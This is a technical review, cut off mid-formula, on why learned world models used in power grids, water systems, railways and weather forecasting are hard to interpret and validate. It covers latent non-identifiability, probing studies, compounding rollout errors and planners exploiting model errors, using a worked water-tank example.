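# Interpreting and validating black-box world models in safety-critical infrastructure

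## World models and their place in infrastructure

A world model is a machine-learning system that predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action. Most published examples come from robotics and driverless cars, but the same technique can forecast a storm, estimate the voltages on a power line after a new factory connects to it, or predict how warm a building will be an hour after the heating goes off. Engineers have long computed such things from equations. A world model instead learns from data, and it is called a black box because users can see its predictions but cannot trace how it produced them from its very large set of numerical weights, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads an equation.

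A black-box model is awkward to use wherever a wrong prediction can hurt people. Operators of power grids, railways and nuclear plants usually have to show that a tool is fit for its job before they rely on it. With a learned model, they can try to work out what its internal quantities represent and how they produce a prediction (interpretability), or they can compare its predictions with real measurements and judge whether it is accurate enough for its intended use (validation). How well either approach works depends a good deal on the kind of model, and the term "world model" covers several kinds.

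The idea of a world model is older than the term "artificial intelligence". *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026), a Stanford policy brief by Zhang, Wald and colleagues, recounts the psychologist Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in which they try out actions before taking them. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term "world model" into machine learning in 1990. His design, summarised in the survey *World Models* (2026), gave a controller an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea with agents that learned to drive virtual cars and play video games inside a simulation generated by the model. *Kairos* (2026) traces the development from that work through PlaNet and Dreamer, which plan or learn inside such simulations, to recent video generators.

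### From a sensor reading to a forecast

Take a water tank that has a base of 10 square metres and overflows at 3.20 metres. Water enters through an unmetered pipe and leaves through a valve at the bottom. Every minute a sensor measures the water level, and an operator sets the valve anywhere between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open). The valve has been closed for a while, and the last three readings were 2.90, 2.95 and 3.00 metres.

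The reading of 3.00 does not settle by itself whether the tank is filling or draining. The record of past readings and valve settings does. Call that record the history, $h_t$. The first part of a world model, the encoder, compresses the history into a list of numbers, the latent state:

$$z_t = e(h_t)$$

The level and the inflow would be enough to describe the tank. No sensor measures the inflow, but it can be calculated from past level readings. If the level rises 5 centimetres a minute and the tank's area is 10 square metres, the inflow is half a cubic metre a minute.

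The dynamics model comes next. It gives a probability distribution over the next latent state, given the present one and the action $a_t$:

$$p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

The output is a distribution because the inflow may change for reasons the sensor doesn't measure. Suppose the fully open valve releases one cubic metre a minute. A well-trained model would then predict, on average, 3.05 metres after a minute with the valve closed, 3.00 with it half open and 2.95 with it fully open. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input, with no new sensor reading until the end, produces a rollout. With the valve closed, the rollout runs 3.05, 3.10, 3.15, 3.20, and the water reaches the brim in four minutes. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) presents this as an algorithm that encodes the observation once, then alternates between choosing an action and sampling the next latent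 state.

A decoder can turn the latent state back into something observable, such as a level in metres or a frame of video. A planner can compare several rollouts and pick the valve setting with the best predicted outcome. Some systems have both, and some have no decoder.

Nobody types the area of the tank or the capacity of the valve into such a model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the standard training objective for a model that predicts observations: adjust the parameters $\theta$ until the recorded next observations $o_{t+1}$ are as probable as possible,

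$$\max_\theta \sum \log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

with the sum running over every recorded step. Latent models learn in a similar way, usually with the encoder and the dynamics model training together. Nothing in this objective requires the latent numbers to stand for level and inflow. That neat reading was a convenience of the toy example, and Zhu cautions that latent and physical states need not match one to one, which is part of why these models are opaque.

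Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that two histories can lead to the same prediction of task performance but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. For example, an encoder for the tank might drop the water temperature, which hardly affects the level from minute to minute, and nobody would notice the omission until the outlet pipe froze.

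### What comes out of the model

For anyone who has to check a world model, the practical difference between the families is in their output.

Latent models make their predictions mainly in a compressed numerical representation. Dreamer learns behaviour from rollouts in that space. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns from video by predicting representations of what comes next rather than pixels. MuZero, a game-playing system, is an extreme case because it predicts only the rewards, values and moves used in its search. Predicting in such a compact space takes little compute, but without a decoder the predictions cannot be compared directly with sensor readings.

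Video generators produce pictures that people can look at. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 renders a scene that a user can move through in real time, although Zhang and colleagues note that at its release in 2025 the scene stayed consistent for only a few minutes before objects began to shift or vanish. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 does more than generate video. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a single network that predicts what follows an action, infers which action caused an observed change, and chooses actions. The danger with video generators is that a convincing picture can be physically wrong, as when a realistic flood creates water from nothing.

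Spatial models output geometry. OccWorld, a driving model, forecasts which parts of the three-dimensional space around a car will be occupied. World Labs' Marble builds explorable 3D scenes from a text or image prompt. Explicit distances and clearances help with checking, but Wang and colleagues point out that the result still depends on detecting and tracking the objects correctly.

Surrogates are the most important kind of world model for infrastructure. A surrogate is a learned model that imitates a slower physics-based simulator and outputs the same quantities, such as pressures, voltages and wind speeds. Engineers can compare these outputs directly with the simulator's and, where instruments exist, with measurements.

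### A narrow sense and a broad one

The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), finds no consensus among researchers on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Some researchers, including the Shanghai team, want a model that yields an understandable internal picture of the situation, and use prediction mainly to train it. Others judge the model by its forecasts and accept weaker interpretability if the forecasts are good.

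Definitions of a world model also differ on whether it must take an agent's action as an input. The narrow definition, which Wang and colleagues adopt, requires this. The broad definition includes any learned simulator of physical dynamics. Learned weather models meet only the broad definition, because forecasters don't act on the weather. Grid surrogates also fall under the broad definition, but they are close to the narrow one because a planner can enter a proposed data centre as an input and see the resulting voltages.

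Zhu observes that a model without an action input averages over whatever actions were in its training data. Suppose the tank's operators always opened the valve once the level passed 3.10 metres. A model trained only on the level readings would correctly forecast that a tank at 3.12 metres is about to drain. If an operator relied on that forecast and left the valve closed, the tank would overflow. The model could therefore predict the old records perfectly and still be useless for deciding whether to open the valve.

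Adding an action input does not automatically solve the problem. *Earth System World Model for What-If Simulations* (2026), a study of land ecosystems, points out that a network can often infer the next state from the history and the outside conditions, and so may do so without using the action. The study's remedy is a gate that sets where the change in the controlled variable comes from. When the user specifies no action, the network predicts that change. When the user specifies one, the action determines the change, and the network computes the remaining variables from the result. The same model can then run as a plain forecast or as a what-if simulation, so it is a world model in both senses of the term.

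### Equations, learned models and digital twins

A physics-based simulator of the tank starts from an equation that an engineer writes down:

$$A \frac{dL}{dt} = q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}$$

Here $L$ is the level, $A$ the area of the base, and the two $q$ terms the flows in and out. An engineer can check $A$ with a tape measure, and if the utility installs a wider tank, only that number has to change. A learned model has no such number, so it needs records from the new tank or evidence that its predictions still hold for it. Wang and colleagues contrast physics-based simulators, which may have stated conditions under which they are valid, with learned ones, which rest on assumptions about their data and how well they generalise.

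Zhang and colleagues, however, describe conventional equation-based simulation as mature but slow, because each new factory or city district requires specialist work and large simulations take a long time to run. Learned models can also depend on traditional ones. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that the US weather agency trained its learned forecasting models on decades of data from its traditional models. Daryl Kleist, deputy director of the centre that built the learned models, attributes much of their skill to that data.

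A digital twin is a digital representation of one particular asset that its operators keep up to date with new measurements. The term describes a role, so a twin can use equations, a learned model, or both. A world model of water tanks in general is not a twin of any particular tank. Vendors use the term more loosely, so it is hard to tell from a product's label what kind of model it contains.

### Three ways to use a prediction

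Wang and colleagues distinguish three modes of use. In the first, planning, the model runs while the plant is operating. Every minute, the tank's controller uses the model to simulate a handful of valve settings, applies the one with the best predicted result, and repeats the process with the next reading. An error in the model can therefore affect the valve within a minute. The planner's search also determines which parts of the model matter, so a bad prediction about an untried valve setting becomes important as soon as the planner picks that setting.

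Engineers can instead use the model to train a control program. The program tries out valve settings on thousands of simulated tanks, and engineers then install only the trained program. An inspector might find no world model in the installed system, but the program can still carry the model's biases.

The remaining use is testing, where the model simulates the tank to evaluate a controller developed elsewhere and issues no commands itself. The value of a passing result depends on whether the model is independent of the controller and whether the simulated conditions cover the real ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a driving model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in that model may drive too fast, and a test in the same model would not reveal the problem.

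Real designs do not always fit a single category. In *ADAPT* (2026), a research system for heating and air conditioning, a generative model forecasts indoor conditions under an assumed control setting, and a separate learned controller compares its possible actions against that baseline. Prediction is more of a challenge than planning in this setting because sensors measure only part of a building's thermal state and conditions vary with the season and climate zone.

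### What is in use in late 2026

The clearest cases of world models in operation are forecasts that people read before making decisions. NOAA runs learned weather models alongside its physics-based ones, and ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* describes a similar arrangement at the European forecasting centre. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) reports that electric utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs. A demand forecaster counts as a world model only if the broad sense is read generously, and a system that ranks which transformer to service first may not count at all. Even so, Wilden found that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

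Waymo uses a world model in the narrow sense, derived from Genie 3, to generate driving scenes for its simulator, but not to drive its cars. Sund & Bælt, the Danish company that manages the Øresund Bridge, uses a digital twin to plan the upkeep of ageing structures. The account in IBM's *Beyond language* comes from the system's supplier and does not specify how much of the twin is learned.

In grid planning, learned models are at the pilot stage. Southern California Edison has tried a learned power-flow model from the company ThinkLabs AI on part of its network. A power-flow calculation finds the voltages and currents across a network for a given pattern of supply and demand, and the utility needs one each time a customer asks to connect. According to the companies' figures in the Los Angeles Times' *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Explore AI-Powered Solutions* (2026),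 an engineer spends about six hours on each project, and the backlog stretches the wait to 30 to 35 days. The learned model processed a year of hourly data for more than 100 circuits in under three minutes. ThinkLabs calls it a "physics-informed AI digital twin", but it learned from tens of thousands of possible power-flow scenarios, so it looks more like a surrogate. The companies' figures measure the model's speed and don't show whether its answers are correct.

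In weather forecasting, ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) presents a real-time demonstration of a model that forecasts directly from observations, without first making the usual physics-based estimate of the current state of the atmosphere.

Other grid projects are still in research. Brookhaven National Laboratory is developing GridSearch, which would screen thousands of possible connection points for large new loads such as data centres. The underlying model comes from an open-source project with contributions from IBM Research, Hydro-Québec and others, according to R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*. Hendrik Hamann, the laboratory's chief AI scientist for the work, claims speedups of up to a thousandfold. Speed matters because operators analyse only a few of the US grid's billions of plausible futures, as he said in a talk that POWER Magazine's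 *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* covered. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is working with MIT on machine learning, which *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) links to the same problem of planning new connections.

The most ambitious uses exist only as proposals. Zhang and colleagues imagine a wildfire commander who could test an evacuation plan before ordering it, using one continuously updated picture of roads, hospitals and the power grid. They also suggest that a city could examine how a failure in one system might spread to others. Fei-Fei Li, a co-author of the brief, runs World Labs, which sells world models, so some optimism about the technology is to be expected. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless say plainly that general-purpose models that reliably predict physical consequences remain a research goal, and that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for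 judging a world model for safety-critical use.

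## Why a learned world model is hard to interpret

An engineer with full access to a world model can print every weight and, for any moment of operation, every number in the latent state. But the engineer cannot tell from these numbers alone which one represents the speed of a train or the pressure in a pipe, or whether the model represents either quantity at all. This opacity has several causes, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

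### Many sets of numbers, one set of predictions

Suppose a train is 100 metres past a signal and moving at 20 metres per second. One model stores its position $p$ and velocity $v$ and updates them every second:

$$p' = p + v, \qquad v' = v$$

Another model stores two different numbers, $u = 2p + 5v$ and $w = p + 3v$, which come to 300 and 160. Its update rule is

$$u' = -u + 4w, \qquad w' = -u + 3w$$

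After one second, the second model has $u = 340$ and $w = 180$. Its decoder computes the position as $3u - 5w$, which gives 120 metres, the same as the first model's prediction. The two models agree for every position and speed, however long the rollout. But neither $u$ nor $w$ is the speed. If the train slows to 10 metres per second at the 100-metre mark, $u$ drops to 250, but $u$ is also 250 for a train travelling at 20 metres per second at the 75-metre mark.

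The trick works for any model with an encoder $e$, a dynamics function $f$ and a decoder $d$. Take any invertible map $T$ of the latent state and define

$$\tilde e = T \circ e, \qquad \tilde f = T \circ f \circ T^{-1}, \qquad \tilde d = d \circ T^{-1}$$

When the model runs, each $T$ cancels with a $T^{-1}$, so $\tilde d \circ \tilde f \circ \tilde e = d \circ f \circ e$. This still holds if the model takes an action as input, since $T$ acts only on the state. Training that scores only the predictions therefore does not favor the readable version. A real latent state may have hundreds of numbers, and $T$ may transform them nonlinearly as well as mix them.

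Models without a decoder, such as V-JEPA 2 and other joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), have a similar problem. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that if a model's prediction error is zero, applying any invertible linear map to its latent state keeps the error at zero. In practice some error remains, but rotations and reflections still leave it unchanged. They also trained separate models on different views of the same scenes and found that a single linear map roughly translated one model's latent state into the other's. A classifier trained on one model could then run on the other without further training. Finding this map takes paired samples, however, and it may not hold on new data. If a utility retrains its model every year, last year's notes on what each number in the latent state means may no longer apply.

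Under strong assumptions, theory can narrow the ambiguity. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a variant that also forces the latent numbers into a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. If the real variables are Gaussian too, a perfectly trained model must recover them up to a rotation or reflection. Among the worlds the proof covers, no other distribution gives this guarantee. But even a rotation can mix variables together, which makes the individual latent numbers hard to interpret. For example, if position and speed are scaled to the same spread and rotated by 45 degrees, each new number is an equal blend of both. *DSReg* (2026) proposes a training method meant to separate the blend into individual variables, leaving only their order and signs undetermined.

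Mixing does not destroy information. In the example, the speed can be recovered as $2w - u$, and a probe (a small model trained to read a known quantity from the latent state) could learn that formula from labelled examples. However, someone has to decide to look for speed before training the probe.

### What training throws away

No probe can recover a variable that the encoder dropped, and what the encoder keeps depends on the training objective.

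A model that reconstructs its observations has to retain what appears in them, roughly in proportion to how much it appears. A railway signal that covers 20 by 20 pixels of a high-definition frame is about one five-thousandth of the picture, so losing it worsens a pixel-by-pixel score only slightly, but a person looking at the reconstructed frame may notice that the signal is missing.

A model that never reconstructs its sensor readings is less closely tied to them. If it only had to predict its own next latent state, its encoder could give the same output for every input. Every prediction would then be right, but the latent state would hold no information about the input. Developers call this collapse and add a term to the objective to prevent it. That term makes the latent numbers vary, but not necessarily with the signal. MuZero instead avoids collapse by predicting rewards, values and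 moves, so its training objective doesn't directly favor keeping information that doesn't affect them.

Yann LeCun, who proposed JEPA, holds that reconstructing pixels wastes a model's capacity on irrelevant details of light and texture. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that perfect pixels are the wrong goal but defends reconstruction as a way to find what a compressed representation has lost. The second point matters more to a safety inspector, because a decoder can be useful for checking even if the planner never needs it. However, a clean reconstruction doesn't prove that the representation preserved what the image shows, since a powerful decoder can add a signal where signals usually stand.

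Board games clearly show what information a world model loses, because the true state is known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of neural network on 20 million games of Othello, in which players place tiles on an 8-by-8 board. The networks saw only the moves and learned to predict the next one, and their top prediction was legal about 90% of the time. When the researchers then trained a network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong, yet the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the right one. On new tasks, the networks also tended to treat positions that allowed the same next moves as if they were the same.

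A learned world model can retain even small effects from its training data. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested video generators on objects that swing because their support moves, such as hanging lamps. A model learned a nonlinear law of motion whose terms accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in training. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to which effects a model will leave out, and an operator who needs to know whether it has captured a particular variable has to test for that variable.

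A planner with a world model is arguably more transparent than an end-to-end policy, a network that maps sensor readings straight to an action. If a tank overflows under an end-to-end policy, the only record the policy leaves of its decision is the valve setting. A planner with a world model also leaves a forecast, so an engineer can check whether the forecast was wrong or the planner was optimizing for the wrong goal. This works only if the forecast is readable, and it shows where the error occurred but not why.

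In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that when a system is assembled from separate parts for perception, parameter estimation and dynamics, engineers can interpret it, verify its parts and audit its answers. Such a system is transparent because its parts exchange named quantities, which a world model trained as a single network generally lacks. Thorpe and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to choose the right parts automatically for each new question.

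### The same readings from different physics

Sometimes a variable is missing from a model because it was never in the training data. For example, two trains might pass a trackside camera at 20 metres per second, one weighing 400 tonnes and the other, with ore in its covered wagons, 1,600 tonnes. As long as they coast on level track, the footage can look the same. If a braking force of 400 kilonewtons then acts on each, the light train stops in 200 metres and the heavy one in 800. A model trained only on footage of coasting trains can predict that footage perfectly and still have no basis for telling the two apart, so inspecting its weights will not reveal which train is heavier.

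Thorpe and colleagues tested this problem in simulated scenes that looked nearly the same but differed in density, friction or viscosity. They showed GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that can answer questions about images, a ball at the top of a ramp with a cup of water or a soft wall in its path. When the prompt specified the release and the collision, the model usually named the relevant effects. It also usually recognized that honey in the cup would slosh less than water, but it often could not determine whether the cup would tip over. In another test, V-JEPA 2 planned a robot arm's push against a wall, but did not reliably adapt the push when the researchers gave the wall the properties of concrete without changing its appearance. The results describe patterns in a handful of scenes, with a simulator as the reference, so they illustrate the failure but do not measure how common it is.

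The hidden quantity can sometimes be estimated with a test. In one demonstration, a robot handling an unknown liquid first makes a test pour, estimates the viscosity from how fast the receiving glass fills, and then plans the real pour. Infrastructure offers fewer chances to run such tests. A train driver can brake lightly early on to feel how heavy the train is, but a grid operator can't disconnect a major line just to see how the grid responds.

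Operators can instead use records of past actions, but these help only if the actions varied. In the water tank example, suppose the operators still set the valve by habit, but the model now receives the valve setting as an input. Opening the valve fully lowers the level by 10 centimetres a minute, but suppose a model trained on their log estimates 5. If the settings differ from habit by only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model can compensate for its error at the habitual settings by misestimating how the level changes regardless of the valve. The remaining error is about half a centimetre a minute, which sensor noise could hide. But if the valve were opened fully when habit would keep it closed, the model's prediction would be off by 5 centimetres a minute.

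*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) derives the general relationship. The squared error on untried actions can exceed the squared error in training by a factor inversely proportional to the variance of the actions in a given state. In the tank that variance is 0.01, so the factor is 100. The paper also proves that a perfectly trained model recovers both the state and its response to actions, up to a rotation, if the actions vary enough and the state meets a condition on its predictability. The proof assumes linear dynamics, Gaussian variables and observations that contain the full state. The last assumption fails for the two trains, because the camera images don't show their weight.

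### Accurate forecasts without the law

Even a model that has all the right variables may predict them by a different rule from the one that governs the system. Astronomy has the classic example. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict positions very precisely without being able to explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity,

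$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies, $r$ the distance between them and $G$ a constant. The same law covers many situations that Kepler's ellipses do not.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. They simulated planets orbiting suns and turned the positions into 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, on these sequences. Its $R^2$ on unseen solar systems was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

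The researchers then tested whether the network relied on forces to predict orbits. If it did, it should need only a few examples to learn to predict the forces themselves. They trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a broader test with 100 artificial tasks based on masses, positions and velocities, the network produced similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

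As a final check, the researchers trained the network on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. The same procedure found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true state. The strange formulas are weak evidence by themselves, because such a search will return a formula for any set of bad predictions. The network's failure to learn forces from a few examples is stronger evidence.

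Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the network's design caused the failure. Each axis was divided into 7,000 bins, and the network received a coordinate as a bin rather than as a number. Every bin started with its own random code, so the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of position from the trained network's codes reached an $R^2$ of only 0.86, which is too inaccurate to give the distances that an inverse-square law requires.

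They trained new transformers on plain coordinates, with noise added to the inputs so that long rollouts would not fly apart, and varied how many past positions the network could see. With only two positions, Newtonian mechanics gives the next one as approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} + \mathbf a(\mathbf r_t)\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\mathbf a$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\Delta t$ the time step. To predict well, the network needs something equivalent to the force, and probes could indeed read the force from it with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With 100 past positions that figure fell to about 0.9, while the dimensions of the ellipse became readable at about 0.998. The network with the long record had become a Keplerian. It also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

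The reply weakens any claim that transformers cannot learn Newtonian mechanics. But it also makes choosing a model harder, because the model that had fitted the curve forecast better, and a buyer who went by test accuracy would have picked it. The experiment was simpler than the original, with one time interval instead of two. A probe also shows only that a quantity can be read from the network, not that the network uses it.

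Other work also finds physical regularities in learned models. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) recovered Kepler's relation between a planet's orbital frequency and the size of its orbit, $f \propto a^{-3/2}$, from simulated trajectories without physical labels. The fitted exponent was −1.4991. In the study of hanging lamps, one model trained only on rendered lamps could make the lamp in a real photograph swing in time with the equation of motion. But *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* counts a law as learned whenever the output obeys it on unseen cases, however the model represents it internally. Meeting that standard is useful evidence of how a model behaves in the range tested, but it does not show what rule the model would follow outside that range.

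### Why video output does not help much

Viewers can catch gross errors by watching the video a model generates. Thorpe and colleagues gave LTX-2, an openly released video generator, the first frame of the ball-and-cup scene and a detailed description of what should follow. Any attentive viewer could see that the ball and the cup moved incorrectly on contact and that the water behaved inconsistently.

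In *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, Chen and Zhu (2026) use "visual conflation" for the assumption that a model that generates realistic video understands physical and causal dynamics. They separate cosmetic faults, such as blurred textures, from violations of physical law, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. Other errors are harder to spot because the footage may look flawless. If a video shows a 1,600-tonne train braking smoothly to a stop in 200 metres, it is dangerously wrong, but a viewer would need to know the train's weight and do the calculation to notice.

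Viewers also can't tell from a video how the model produced it. The two train models from the first example could render identical footage, one from the internal values 100 and 20 and the other from 300 and 160, because the decoder undoes the mixing when it produces the video. A video is another prediction to compare with measurements, as benchmarks of physical realism try to do.

### Secrecy is a separate problem

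A supplier may also withhold the weights, the training data or both. Commercial secrecy often accompanies technical opacity, but either can occur alone. Although LTX-2 and V-JEPA 2 are public, downloading LTX-2's roughly 19 billion parameters does not show how the model represents viscosity. A conventional simulator sold without its source code may be closed to the customer even though the engineers who wrote it can explain every line.

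A contract can require a developer to disclose a secret model, and a regulator can demand confidential access to it, but neither can make its weights understandable. Access is still useful. Liu and colleagues could find the fault in the orbit network's coordinates only because its developers had released the trained network. Outside researchers can study a closed commercial product like GPT-5.5 only through its answers.

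An operator may find the training data more useful than the model's weights. The tank's log would immediately show how rarely anyone had operated the valve differently from usual, and a list of the filmed trains would show whether any of them carried ore.

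## How a prediction error becomes a physical failure

A wrong forecast does no damage until a person or a controller acts on it. Wang and colleagues divide the route from error to harm into six stages: data and observations, state and memory, dynamics and imagination (the rollouts), evaluation and planning, action and control, and feedback and update. The stages are functions, and a single network may perform several of them.

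### One frozen reading

Suppose the water tank, which overflows at 3.20 metres, stands above a pump room. The valve is closed, and the water is at 3.00 metres and rising 5 centimetres a minute. A planner must keep the tank as full as possible without letting the level pass 3.15 metres.

Then the sensor link freezes and keeps sending 3.00. After two minutes the water has reached 3.10 metres, but the last three readings are identical. The encoder therefore computes a latent state that corresponds to zero inflow. The dynamics model then predicts, correctly for a tank with no inflow, that the level will stay at 3.00 metres with the valve closed. The planner keeps the valve shut because, under this prediction, opening it would only waste water.

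Two minutes later the tank is full to the brim. The link recovers at that moment and the controller signals the valve to open fully, but the motor takes a minute to open it. Until the valve is halfway open, more water enters the tank than leaves, and about 125 litres overflow into the pump room.

The error also remains in the log, which the next version of the model will train on. The log shows the water level holding steady for three minutes with the valve closed, then jumping 20 centimetres in one minute. The record could have been worse if an attendant had rushed to open the valve by hand. A log that kept only the planner's command would then show the water falling while the valve was closed. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained on such records learns to attribute effects to actions that nobody took.

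They assign a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong, which here is the observations. The wet floor alone would not tell an investigator that, because the same overflow could have started at any stage:

| Stage | How the overflow could start there |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | The sensor link repeats an old reading |
| State and memory | The readings are right, but the latent state still reflects yesterday's inflow |
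| Dynamics and imagination | The latent state is right, but the model predicts too slow a rise |
| Evaluation and planning | The forecast shows an overflow, but the planner's objective puts no cost on spilled water |
| Action and control | The planner orders the valve open and the valve sticks |
| Feedback and update | Retraining on a faulty log spoils a model that used to be right |

Many prediction errors have no physical effect. Underestimating the tank level by 5 centimetres makes no difference when the tank is half empty, because the planner would choose the same valve setting, but near 3.15 metres it might change the choice. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant judgement, such as which plans are feasible or which is safest. Average accuracy is a poor guide to such errors. One study they review found that a model's accuracy in predicting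 the next step need not correlate with the performance of a controller that uses it.

Their chains describe possible causes rather than reconstructed accidents, and studies of real systems often lack the records needed to trace an error from one stage to the next. An attacker can also start such a chain deliberately by corrupting the training data or a sensor feed.

### How errors grow during a rollout

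The frozen sensor gave the model a wrong starting point. A rollout can drift even when the starting point is perfect, because each prediction becomes the input to the next.

Let $F$ be the real dynamics and $f$ the learned model. Both start from the same state and receive the same actions, and after $k$ steps the true state is $x_k$ and the predicted one $\hat x_k$. Assume that the model's error in a single step is never more than $\varepsilon$, and that $f$ stretches the distance between any two states by a factor of at most $L$. Then

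$$|\hat x_{k+1} - x_{k+1}| \le |f(\hat x_k) - f(x_k)| + |f(x_k) - F(x_k)| \le L\,|\hat x_k - x_k| + \varepsilon.$$

The first term is the old error carried forward, and the second is the new error from this step. Starting from zero, the bound grows from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon(1+L)$ to $\varepsilon(1+L+L^2)$, so after $H$ steps the error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

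or simply $\varepsilon H$ if $L = 1$.

If the one-step error is 0.01 metres and the rollout is 50 steps long, the bound is about 11.6 metres for $L = 1.1$, 0.5 metres for $L = 1$, and about 0.1 metres for $L = 0.9$. With $L = 0.9$, the bound never exceeds 0.1 metres, however long the rollout is. The tank has $L = 1$ if the outflow depends only on the valve, because a difference between two levels then stays the same. If a fuller tank also drains faster, the two levels converge and $L$ is below 1. In other systems, such as the weather, small differences can grow.

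Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this bound that also covers random dynamics. They showed that $L$ can be the stretching factor of the model or of the real system, whichever is smaller, since the derivation also works with $f$ and $F$ swapped. A developer can therefore tighten the bound by building a model with a small $L$. But if the real system separates nearby states faster than the model does, the one-step error will rise and may cancel the gain.

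The bound is often very loose. Here it allows an error of 11.6 metres in a tank that overflows at 3.20 metres. The error would reach the bound only if the model were off by a full centimetre at every step, always in the direction that increases the total error, and if every step also multiplied the existing error by the maximum factor, $L$. If the errors were instead a centimetre up or down at random and $L$ were 1, the typical error after 50 steps would be about 7 centimetres, against a bound of 50. Still, Asadi and colleagues show that the worst case can occur in simple linear systems, so an engineer who knows only $\varepsilon$ and $L$ can't assume a tighter bound.

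The formula for the bound requires the largest one-step error over every state and action that could occur in the rollout. Tests usually measure the average error over recorded data instead. If an engineer uses that average in the formula, the real error can exceed the calculated bound.

Some developers avoid feeding a model's predictions back into it. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, train a model to predict a whole block of future states in one pass from the current state and a planned series of actions. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) had earlier reported that a multi-step model made smaller long-range errors than a one-step model on a simulated lunar landing. Predicting in blocks removes one way for errors to build up, but the model can still be wrong about actions that its training data hardly covered.

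### When a planner finds the model's mistakes

The derivation above fixed the actions in advance. A planner instead chooses actions for their predicted results, so it tends to pick those whose results the model overestimates. Suppose it compares 100 valve schedules that are equally good, and the model's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The schedule with the best score will, on average, look about 2.5 centimetres better than it is. Comparing more schedules widens this gap. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it can happen without the planner having any information about the model's flaws, because searching for the best score is enough.

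Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in DINO-WM, a publicly released latent world model. In the Wall task, a simulated agent has to reach a goal by passing through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples new ones around those, for 30 rounds. The researchers ran each round's plan in the simulator on 148 problems. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, although the predicted cost kept falling. The planner found a working plan in at least one of the 30 rounds for 122 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. When planning continued to 60 rounds, success fell to 28%.

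Some planners did better. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems it had solved partway through planning. In the other six, it lost at most 8%. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) also found that all its planners overestimated their results, but by similar amounts. It found no evidence that combining gradient-based search with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. Some overestimation was expected because the researchers had trained the model's estimate of future reward to lean high.

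*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general result about policies, which are rules for choosing actions. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. Apart from trivial cases, any model whose ranking of policies does not exactly match the true ranking is exploitable once the set of policies is rich enough, even if that set contains only nearly optimal ones. The reversal may be too small to matter, however, and the proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, whereas the levels and flows in a real plant are continuous.

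The paper therefore also asks how far ahead a planner can look before a large reversal becomes possible. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator can tolerate reversals of size $\tau$, the guarantee holds up to an effective horizon of

$$\frac{(1+\tau) + \sqrt{(1-\tau)^2 + 4\tau/\delta}}{2}$$

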